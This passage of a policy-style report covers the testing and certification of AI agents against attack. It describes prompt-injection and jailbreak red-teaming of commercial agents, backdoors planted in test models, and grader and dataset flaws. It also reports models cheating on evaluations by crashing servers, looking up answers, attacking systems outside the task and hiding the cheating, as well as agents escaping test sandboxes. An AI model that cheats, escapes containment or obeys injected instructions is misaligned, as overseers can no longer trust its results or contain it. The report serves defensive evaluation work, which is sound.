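Security tests can also separate serious failures from minor ones. CAISI's January 2025 study covered five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the harm varied greatly between tasks. The bank should likewise want separate figures for a wrongful €60 refund and for the disclosure of a customer's records.

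When CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, 25 attempts would have made success almost certain. The lower figure means that the chances were uneven, with some attacks eventually working and others almost never working. A laboratory therefore has to repeat attacks to find out what a persistent attacker can achieve, because it cannot calculate this from the average success rate of single attempts.

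How an agent operates also affects how well it resists attacks. In the 2026 competition, participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.6% of attempts when it used text-based tools and in 1.1% when it operated a computer through the screen. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 8.9% and 16.2%. If the bank later lets its agent click through web pages, the earlier test result no longer applies.

Simulations can have bugs and missing tasks. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding tasks that it lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address. An agent can also pass by ignoring all its email, which would give an attack success rate of 0%, so testers should record how many honest refund requests it handles correctly during the same test.

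A simulation of the workplace may leave out the actual product's servers, logins and browser, and attackers can combine weaknesses in these with weaknesses in the model. CAISI did so in July 2025, when it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new vulnerabilities in the software but at first thought the product's other protections made them impossible to exploit. They then added a hijacking attack on the model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If one laboratory had tested only the software and another only the model, both might have missed this attack.

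From May 2025, UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help make biological weapons. For these jailbreak tests, OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger, and thought that anyone developing a general jailbreak would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban them.

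Testers with more access than an outsider find flaws faster, so their success rate overstates the danger from an ordinary user. Their access also lets the developer learn about a flaw before an attacker finds it.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", programs that detect and block jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were released. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic to CAISI's research and evaluations.

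These accounts come from the companies and the testers. They are good evidence that outside testers found real flaws and that the developers fixed them, since a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. They are much weaker evidence of how many flaws remain. The tests were meant to find and repair weaknesses, so they had no pass mark, and OpenAI's account gives no success rate for the repaired agent.

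The British and American institutes also test models together for other purposes. For example, UK AISI lists a joint assessment of the model Kimi K3 that tested its cyber capability, not its resistance to attack.

### Mathematical guarantees

For image classifiers, a method called randomised smoothing covers every possible attack up to a certain size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has the model classify all of them and takes the most common answer. An attacker who changes the original image slightly also shifts the collection of noisy copies slightly. The old and new collections overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much.

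The guarantee puts a number on "slightly". If the model gives the winning answer for at least a share pA of the noisy copies and every other answer for at most a share pB, the result of the vote stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

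Suppose the operator adds noise of σ = 0.5 to copies of an image whose values run from 0 to 1, and the model answers "stop sign" for 90% of the copies and "speed limit" for 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change smaller than 0.64 can alter the vote. In practice, the operator estimates the two shares from a sample of copies, so a small chance of error remains.

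The guarantee covers only very small changes to an image. Turning one black pixel white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the limit of 0.64. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit allows each value to change by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The method can therefore guarantee resistance to faint alterations that no person would see, but not to a sticker on the sign. Adding more noise would raise the limit but make the model worse at recognising ordinary images.

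This is difficult to apply to the refund agent. The fraudster writes the whole email instead of slightly changing an honest one. Text also has no natural equivalent of a small change, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, but the guarantee then covers only attackers who can alter a limited number of words.

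Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable vote may need hundreds or thousands of runs of the model and an agent makes many decisions in one task. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so it protects an agent's wrong decision to approve a refund as well as it would a correct one.

The bank still has to rely on controls outside the model, such as the refund limit, for firm guarantees. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their competition. As well as training the model to resist attacks, they recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

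### When the grader is wrong

Laboratories use programs to decide which attacks succeeded, because people are too slow to judge thousands of them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that the grader is often a language model. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged the final reply, mainly on whether it concealed the attack. The reply had to score above 7 out of 10, a threshold that the organisers based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune on their own data.

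Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader's errors affect the result. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Yet one system measures 60% and the other 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each. Rates of 90% and 30% for TPR and FPR would give the first figure, and rates of 76% and 16% the second. A buyer would see a difference in security where there is none.

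Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

When attacks rarely succeed, as a bank would hope, most of the successes a grader reports can be false alarms. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the grader detects 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures (invented numbers). The measured rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the reported successes are false. A grader that misses successes is more dangerous, because it makes the agent look safer than it is. If it detects only 80% of them, 300 trials with no reported success put the upper bound on the true rate at 1.25% instead of 1%. The remedy is to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions separately for each system and each kind of attack.

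The test cases can be wrong too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that another study had used as examples of political activity forbidden by OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two would not, and the other seven were borderline. The payment record can show that the refund agent paid, but the testers still need a clear rule for which refunds are forbidden.

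### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Graders also face models that find ways around the task. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. The measurement is wrong whether or not the model intended to deceive.

A search of CAISI's records of past evaluations, done with an AI tool, found two kinds of cheating. In some cases, the model looked up the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. In others, it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. On one internal benchmark, CAISI asked models to exploit a specific vulnerability in a server, and some of them instead overloaded the server until it crashed. Cheating of this kind produced a successful result in at least 4.8% of the records for that benchmark. On two public benchmarks,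 the shares were between 0.1% and 0.3%. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed cases.

In July 2026 UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for the answer or attacked computers that were not part of the task, and one tried to get into UK AISI's own systems from outside. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

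When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. UK AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand, which is slow, and believes that no undetected cheating has affected the results.

All of these were tests of what models can do, and cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. In a security test, cheating becomes a problem when an AI system plays the attacker. CAISI, for example, used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If a laboratory tests the refund agent with an AI attacker, the attacker might crash the simulated payment system or edit its records, and a careless grader would count this as a successful fraud, making the agent look weaker than it is. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing the records of each run, closing loopholes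 in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the instructions.

The agent under attack can distort the result in the opposite direction if it recognises that it is being tested. A simulated inbox may contain customers with placeholder names, no messages older than a week and payments that never reach a bank. If these details make the model more suspicious than it would be of a real inbox, the measured attack success rate will be too low. Testers can look for this effect by varying the realism of a scenario and comparing the results. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, but UK AISI's experience with cheating suggests that a model may notice without writing it down.

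### Comparing results between laboratories

Before comparing two agents by their attack success rates, a certifier must check that the rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions. First, both rates must refer to the same kind of attacker, goals, number of tries and definition of success. Second, each laboratory must have measured its rate accurately, with suitable test cases and a grader whose errors it knows. A rate reported without this information is of little use outside the laboratory that produced it.

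Governments have begun to agree on some common practices for evaluating AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes, including those of Britain, the United States and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In February 2026 its members agreed on principles such as reproducibility and transparency, as MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported. They did not settle how to extend evaluations from models to whole systems, the step that matters most for an agent.

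In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It deals with existing automated evaluations, because new outside evaluators will probably run these first. Such tests are consistent and can cover many models. For security, though, a ready-made automated test is usually a fixed set of attacks, so a laboratory that followed the guidance perfectly could still miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find.

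NIST has taken a different approach by helping each organisation design its own assessment. It announced a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages and starts from what the organisation wants to find out. The result is a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of "events" and "tools" for testing the system and collecting data on the concepts the organisation cares about. For the refund agent, one event might be a week of simulated correspondence with hostile emails mixed in, and another an attack by human experts. The framework is meant to suit every type of AI system and covers much more than security. A second bank could follow it just as carefully and design different tests, so a certifier would still need a common method to compare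 the two banks' agents.

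## What data would realistic security tests need?

Two laboratories can follow the same method and still report different results if they test with different data. For the bank's refund agent, the validation data would include a mailbox of customer correspondence with hostile emails mixed in, the matching account and payment records, and a ruling on which refunds the bank allows.

Good data are scarce partly because the requirements conflict. Customer emails make realistic test data, but they are private. Anybody can check a published test set for errors, but developers can also train on it. Researchers who test intrusion detectors (programs that look for attacks in network traffic) have faced these conflicts since the 1990s, and outsiders found serious errors in their best-known datasets. Datasets for testing AI systems are newer, but critics have already found comparable errors in some.

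### Requirements for validation data

A test needs realistic normal messages as well as attacks to measure how often a defence hinders honest customers. Real mail includes misspelt complaints, long forwarded chains and angry demands such as "refund me immediately", which a crude filter might mistake for an attack.

The attacks in the test data have to match a stated threat. If a bank fears a fraudster who can only send email, it would have little use for a collection of tricks for making a chatbot insult people, or for attacks that assume access to the bank's servers.

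Each message also needs a reliable label that records whether it is an attack. When attacks are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors badly distorts the test results. Suppose a million messages contain 100 attacks, and the people who label them mistake one harmless message in 1,000 for an attack. About 1,000 harmless messages are then labelled as attacks, alongside the 100 real ones. A perfect filter would flag only the 100 real attacks, and the laboratory would conclude that it had missed 91% of the attacks.

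The laboratory has to keep its test data secret to prevent contamination, in which test data end up in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, since developers collect text in bulk from the web, where datasets are published. Training a model on known attacks is a legitimate way to strengthen it, but those attacks then no longer measure how the model copes with unfamiliar ones.

Secret data also need regular renewal. Attackers invent new methods, customers write about new products, and developers who see their scores after every attempt gradually learn what the test contains.

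The laboratory has to know where each item of data came from and who has changed it since. Otherwise it cannot tell whether an attacker has tampered with the data, or whether near-copies of the same email appear in both the training set and the test set.

Finally, everyone involved needs a lawful way to share the data. Customer emails contain personal data, the record of a successful fraud may be commercially sensitive, and a government may classify what it knows about another state's methods.

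### When attacks are rare

Suppose the bank puts a filter in front of its agent. The filter catches 99% of malicious messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. The developer tests it on equal numbers of both, but in the bank's real mail only one message in 10,000 is malicious.

| | Balanced test set | Real mail |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious messages | 5,000 | 100 |
| Malicious messages flagged | 4,950 | 99 |
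| Harmless messages flagged | 50 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99% | About 1% |

The filter's two error rates are the same in both columns, and only the mix of messages has changed. But the bank's staff now have to check 10,098 alarms to find 99 attacks, and they will probably stop reading the alarms carefully. For half the alarms to be real attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.01% of harmless messages.

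A laboratory can discover this problem without copying the real proportions, by measuring the two rates on separate collections and calculating the share of correct alarms for any mix. But it needs many harmless messages to measure a very low false alarm rate. By the rule of 3/n, it would have to test 30,000 harmless messages without one false alarm to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%. The messages also have to be as varied as real mail, or the filter will make fewer mistakes in the laboratory than at the bank.

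### Lessons from intrusion detection

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It simulated the network of an imaginary air force base. It created both the normal traffic and the attacks artificially, because real traffic was private and records of real intrusions were sensitive. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe the traffic and the attacks as realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

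McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), argued that the laboratory had not demonstrated that its artificial traffic resembled what it had observed at air force bases. The laboratory published few of the statistics behind this claim. In particular, it did not show that a detector would raise as many false alarms on the artificial traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed data from badly written software, some of which looks like an attack, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it.

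He also calculated average data rates of about 9 to 51 kilobits per second for four days of the recordings. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500 kilobits per second. Since a busier network should produce more false alarms, the published false alarm rates may be lower than those in real use.

The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Only about a fifth were probes, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses without yet exploiting them, although probes were by far the most commonly reported attacks in practice. In the test phase, 45 attacks targeted one computer and 28 another, while most of the simulated base received nothing worse than probes. A developer could have improved a detector's score by configuring it to monitor only a few machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

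His critique concentrates on the 1998 data. He accepted that using artificial data might have made no difference to the results, but he argued that the evaluators had to show this and complained that they had not run a pilot study. Such a study would be practical for the refund agent. The bank could run a filter on its real mail, on its own premises, and then on artificial mail. If the false alarm rates were similar, the bank could send the artificial mail to an outside laboratory with more confidence, and no customer's email would leave the building.

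Researchers derived the KDD Cup 1999 dataset from the DARPA recordings. In 2009 another group reshuffled and restructured that dataset to remove some of its faults, and named the result NSL-KDD. *Intrusion Detection with Machine Learning Using Open-Sourced Datasets* (2021) still used NSL-KDD to compare detectors, more than twenty years after the DARPA simulation.

It also used a newer dataset, CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), the institute recorded the network traffic from 3 to 7 July 2017, mixing normal activity with simulated attacks. The recordings total more than 40 gigabytes and include 14 types of attack. A program called CICFlowMeter turned them into "flows", summaries of the exchanges between pairs of computers, which researchers use to train and test detectors.

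Users then found many errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists duplicated packets, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) traces many of the problems to CICFlowMeter and also reports errors in how the attacks were simulated. According to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), the program's flaws included a basic misunderstanding of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Other datasets made with CICFlowMeter may therefore have similar faults.

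Research cited in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) shows that these errors substantially changed the measured performance of detectors. Researchers also used the dataset inconsistently. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that no two of the CIC-IDS2017 papers it compared used the same mix of attack types, because researchers had merged some types, dropped others or used only a sample of the flows.

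Other researchers have since repaired or rewritten the program and rerun it on the original recordings. But a corrected dataset still has the proportions and gaps of the original. After cleaning, the version used in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* had about 1.7 million flows, about one in six of them attacks. On that mix, about 95% of the alarms from the bank's filter would be correct. The same version had only 104 attacks on websites, 32 of them for testing, so a single mistake would change the measured detection rate by three percentage points. CIC-IDS2017 was still one of the most used datasets of its kind in November 2026.

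### Models with planted backdoors

The most ambitious government collection of AI security test data came from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI aimed to detect backdoors, also called trojans, in finished models whose training the buyer had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports that NIST and its partners built 19,264 models between 2020 and the end of the programme, and planted backdoors in about half of them.

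*Cassandra* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, describes early rounds in which simple models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto pictures of roads. The testers planted a backdoor by adding a coloured shape to some training images and changing the labels on those images. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models of up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

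The labels for planted backdoors are more reliable than most, because NIST knew which models it had tampered with. The "clean" label is less certain, because models can learn false shortcuts from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. If so, a detector that flags the model is marked wrong even though it has found a real weakness. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout the programme.

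The backdoors in the test models were also easier to detect than some real ones might be. In a 2024 round with language models, NIST accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The best detectors from four teams separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly, but the test set had only 12 models. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 rejected models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors did no better than random guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round with models that answered questions about a text, however, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept an unreliable backdoor, so a realistic test set should include both reliable and unreliable ones.

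Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which is useful for comparing detectors but gives a poor idea of how many alarms a buyer would face. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor (an invented figure), and a detector caught 99% of those but also flagged 1% of clean models, only about 9% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

NIST published the training portions of the datasets, but fewer outside researchers have used them than the programme's managers had hoped. The datasets are of limited use for certifying the refund agent in 2026. Only 194 of the 19,264 models come from the large language model rounds, and the programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or the largest commercial models. Detectors developed for images often failed on text, so a detector's good results on the older models are weak evidence that it would work on newer ones.

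### Simulated workplaces for agents

The most widely used test data for prompt injection come from AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. CAISI extended it for its January 2025 tests. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, reports that AgentDojo version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, each combining a legitimate task with an attacker's goal. Of these, 560 are in the office and 144 in the bank.

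AgentDojo places hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks what it did, such as whether it sent an email or transferred money. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this avoids relying on a language model as grader. But a fixed check can be too crude. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that four of five benchmarks it examined judge attacks mainly by such yes-or-no rules.

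Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found two faults in AgentDojo's test cases. In some, the hostile text replaces information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent cannot complete its task even if it ignores the attack. In others, the check is too strict. For example, an agent asked to send somebody a summary of an article fails if the recipient gets two messages instead of one. Correcting these faults raised the share of legitimate tasks that a GPT-4o agent completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

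The weakness of the supplied attacks matters more for certification. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence in which a second language model rewrites everything the agent's tools return, leaving out suspicious instructions. On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of the supplied attacks against GPT-4o from 58% to 0%, so a certificate based on those attacks would have shown a perfect result. They then tried new types of deception and a program that adapted its attacks to the defence, and 30% of the attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded.

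Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a more serious error in Agent Security Bench, a rival dataset with 400 test cases. It counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool controlled by the attacker, but it adds such tools to the agent's selection even when the agent has not chosen them. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. The researchers recommend against using this dataset for future security evaluations. They also recommend against InjecAgent, because it does not record whether the agent can still do its job. They suggest their corrected version of AgentDojo instead. They were also promoting their own defence, but others can check the corrections because they released the revised benchmarks.

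Contamination is becoming harder to rule out. AgentDojo has been public since June 2024. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could argue that their models had not trained on it because the models' training data ended before then. That argument does not work for current models, whose training data may include AgentDojo's cases, papers about them or attacks copied from them.

AgentDyn, a 2026 successor, has 60 legitimate tasks and 28 attack goals in shopping, daily life and work on the software site GitHub. Its tasks are longer, and *StepGuard* (2026) notes that they include helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can no longer do well by ignoring every instruction it reads. The refund agent must also follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a customer's "please use the order number below". *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that in AgentDyn's own tests, a strict defence called CaMeL stopped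 every attack but left the agent unable to complete any of the legitimate tasks.

AgentDyn's 560 test cases come from combining tasks with attack goals within each setting, so they are less varied than 560 independent cases would be. Similarly, sending 30 emails ten times each does not give 300 independent trials. *AutoDojo* is a generative benchmark, an approach that could in principle supply fresh cases and so reduce the need to keep test cases secret. The generator would still need checking, because a program can repeat one idea in thousands of wordings.

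Researchers still use the original AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* compared 13 models on it in May 2026, and *SecOPD* included it among its tests in August, using one of the benchmark's fixed attacks. AgentDojo is a reasonable first check and makes results easy to compare with earlier research, but a certifier would need other attacks.

### Attack prompts and company records

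Simpler datasets contain only prompts, with no simulated workplace. Some contain injected instructions, often built from a few templates, such as text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Others contain harmful requests. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether agents refuse multi-step tasks involving fraud, cybercrime and harassment. A bank could not use it to measure resistance to prompt injection, because AgentHarm's harmful requests come from the user, whereas the bank's customers are mostly honest and the danger is in the text the agent reads.

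Prompt sets are cheap to run and easy to share, but their labels can be doubtful. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, found that only one of ten political requests labelled "forbidden" was clearly against the rules. Once a set is public, developers can also block its exact wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

Companies that run AI systems are better placed to collect realistic attacks. Their logs may contain attempts by criminals, their own red teams write new attacks, and outside testers such as UK AISI report flaws to them. But an outside laboratory usually learns about these records only if the company publishes or shares them, so it cannot assess their size, accuracy or gaps. The records are also biased towards attacks that somebody noticed. For example, a bank might never record a prompt injection that caused a plausible €60 refund.

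Ordinary cyber security already shares such information through public databases, which give each reported software vulnerability a number and a standard description. Vendors refer to these numbers when they release patches. In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) propose a similar database of attacks on AI-based security tools, with access to datasets for strengthening the tools. They note that network operators dislike sharing data with each other, but many already send data to their security software vendors in return for better protection. A bank might likewise contribute records of fraud attempts against it to a common test set if it received other banks' records, or the results of tests based on them.

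### Testing on data that nobody else sees

NIST launched a general service for secret test data in July 2026. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a "sequestered" testbed, meaning that NIST holds the test data and runs the models on them itself. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July, data providers supply a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and they learn how leading models perform. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST publishes each model's name and scores.

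TrojAI used sequestered testing for years. Each team packaged its backdoor detector with all the software it needed and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the package on a virtual machine, with no internet access and isolated from every other run, and returned the scores and relevant logs. Teams could try their package on a small sample first, because software that works on its author's computer often fails on another. NIST decided against sending the test data to the teams, because people could then have studied the models by hand instead of relying on their detectors.

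Commercial AI models complicate this arrangement. If a developer will not hand over a model, the laboratory has to query it over the internet, which sends every test question to the developer's computers. The data then remain secret only if the developer keeps its promise not to store or train on them.

AITE opened with three tasks in which a model receives text and images and answers in text. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one concerns the control of quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and has 641 trials. Another concerns variations in the human genome and has 10,000 trials. In the third, which has 3,000 trials, models must recognise public safety events in imagery. All three measure how accurately a model does ordinary work when nobody is trying to deceive it, so none is a security test.

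The programme is also at an early stage. It started with results from a single model, and the evaluation period began in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST will accept very few further tests and models in the first phase, though it hopes to have hundreds of tasks eventually. It warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data.

A bank could in principle offer AITE a collection of emails for models to sort into harmless and hostile, which would allow a fair comparison of filters on unpublished data. Testing the refund agent would require more, including a simulated bank in which the agent can act and attackers who respond to its defences. A fixed set of questions can't provide either of these, even if NIST protects it well.

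NIST says it will treat the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. Classified attacks would need separate arrangements, such as those for the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. For private data, NIST is working with OpenMined, the developer of PySyft, on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the owner's data. Such software could let a laboratory test a filter on the bank's mail without copying the mail.

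Both sides still need a contract on who may use the data and for what, because technology does not settle this. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a template from another of its evaluation programmes, covers the transfer of software, access credentials and AI-generated data, and cites the laws that allow NIST to receive them. An agreement for the bank would be harder to write because it would also have to cover customers' personal data.

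### Testing security tools like medicines

Begoli and colleagues, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, suggest that governments require staged testing of AI-based security tools, modelled on clinical trials. A vaccine goes through small, controlled studies before doctors give it to many people, and regulators continue to watch for harm afterwards. The proposal concerns tools that defend networks, so it would apply directly to the bank's email filter. It could be adapted to the refund agent as follows:

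| Phase | What testers do | Possible test of the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts examine the design and run small tests | Specialists examine how the agent separates customers' text from the bank's instructions |
| 2 | Testers use malicious and harmless material in a controlled environment | The agent handles prepared emails in a simulated bank |
| 3 | Testers match the real mix of threats on a large scale and run a limited pilot | The agent handles some of the bank's real mail under supervision |
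| 4 | The operator monitors the tool in use and can withdraw it | The bank reports successful attacks, and the certifier can suspend the certificate |

The Oak Ridge researchers had experience of the earlier phases. They found that vendors' sales pitches obscured the merits of their products, so explanations of a design were not enough. In tests for the US Navy, they ran antivirus tools on 100,000 files and exposed network monitoring tools to hundreds of simulated attack campaigns. They had not yet run a pilot in a real network.

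The proposed pilot uses "honeypots" in place of a placebo. A honeypot is a decoy computer set up like a real one but without the defence under test. If attackers break into the decoys much more often than into the protected machines, the defence probably works. The comparison is weaker than in a drug trial, though, because an attacker, unlike a virus, may recognise a decoy and avoid it, or choose it because it is easier to break into.

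A pilot is also slow when attacks are rare. If the bank receives 1,000 emails a day and one in 10,000 is hostile, it will see one attack every ten days and need more than eight years to see 300. Begoli and colleagues suggest hiring red teams to speed up the process. The bank would then be measuring resistance to its red team rather than to real attackers, so the pilot would be most useful for measuring false alarms and lost refunds on honest mail, which is plentiful.

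Withdrawing a tool may be difficult too. Begoli and colleagues observe that a contract may tie a customer to a vendor, or the customer may be reluctant to abandon a tool it has paid for. They also accept that testing cannot rule out every attack. The order of the phases is still sensible, since a design that fails cheap laboratory tests should not reach the bank's customers. But the phases do not supply the realistic data that large-scale testing needs.

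### Secrecy against outside scrutiny

There is a strong case for keeping test data secret when developers have an incentive to score well. TrojAI's detectors tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training models that did not carry over to others. Combining several detectors improved results on the secret test models, but the gains were less consistent on a further set NIST had held back. A developer can tune a system to a secret test without seeing it, by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the best score. NIST limited how often teams could submit, and a certifier should do the same.

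However, secrecy would have prevented much of the criticism that improved earlier datasets. McHugh could calculate the DARPA data rates because Lincoln Laboratory had released its recordings. Researchers could correct CIC-IDS2017 because the original traffic was available, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could find the faults in AgentDojo because its cases and checks were public. In a secret test set, similar errors could affect certificates for years, and a vendor that failed could not show that the test was wrong.

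A certification scheme can keep the current test items secret and publish nearly everything else, including how it collected the data, how many attacks and normal messages there are, how people assigned the labels, how often they disagreed, and a sample set made in the same way. It can also let independent reviewers examine the secret items under a confidentiality agreement. If a vendor fails, the scheme can give it enough detail to challenge individual cases. Begoli and colleagues suggest publishing test sets after retiring them, which would let outsiders find errors and check old results.

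The scheme has to pay to replace the test data it retires and publishes. Criminals can copy a published prompt injection, so the scheme should hold back attacks that still work on systems in use. It also cannot publish real customer emails just because a test has ended. Only independent reviewers could check those, and the scheme would need to choose people whom neither the vendors nor the laboratory pay to be lenient.

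## What does a testing facility for AI security need?

Besides good test emails, a laboratory needs a test environment where it can attack the refund agent. The environment must behave like a bank, record what happens and stop the agent from reaching anything real. Containing agents proved difficult in 2026, when agents from several leading AI developers got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

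*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) calls such a facility a sandbox, meaning a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, and divides it into eight components. In the bank's case, the system under test is the refund agent, and the environment is the simulated mailbox, customers and payment system. A boundary separates both from the outside world. Testers vary the inputs, such as the hostile emails, and instruments measure what the agent does. Staff need a way to intervene, such as a switch that cuts the agent's network connection. The test leaves records, and the eighth component is the residual risk, meaning whatever the test failed to cover or contain.

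A laboratory can use the list to find what it lacks. For example, a very realistic simulation is of little use if the laboratory didn't log which email the agent read just before it paid a forbidden refund.

### Levels of access to the model

The developer decides how much of the model a laboratory can examine, and this limits what the laboratory can find.

| Access | What testers can find | What they may miss |
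|---|---|---|
| Public interface, as customers use it | Whether an outsider's attack works on the finished product, with its filters and account bans | Which layer stopped a failed attack, and what would happen if that layer failed |
| Reduced safeguards, with some protections switched off | How well each layer works alone, and what the model does without its filters | Weaknesses that are visible only in the model's internal numbers |
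| Full weights | Attacks calculated from those numbers, signs of a backdoor, and whether further training removes the safeguards | Flaws in the surrounding product, unless the laboratory has that too |

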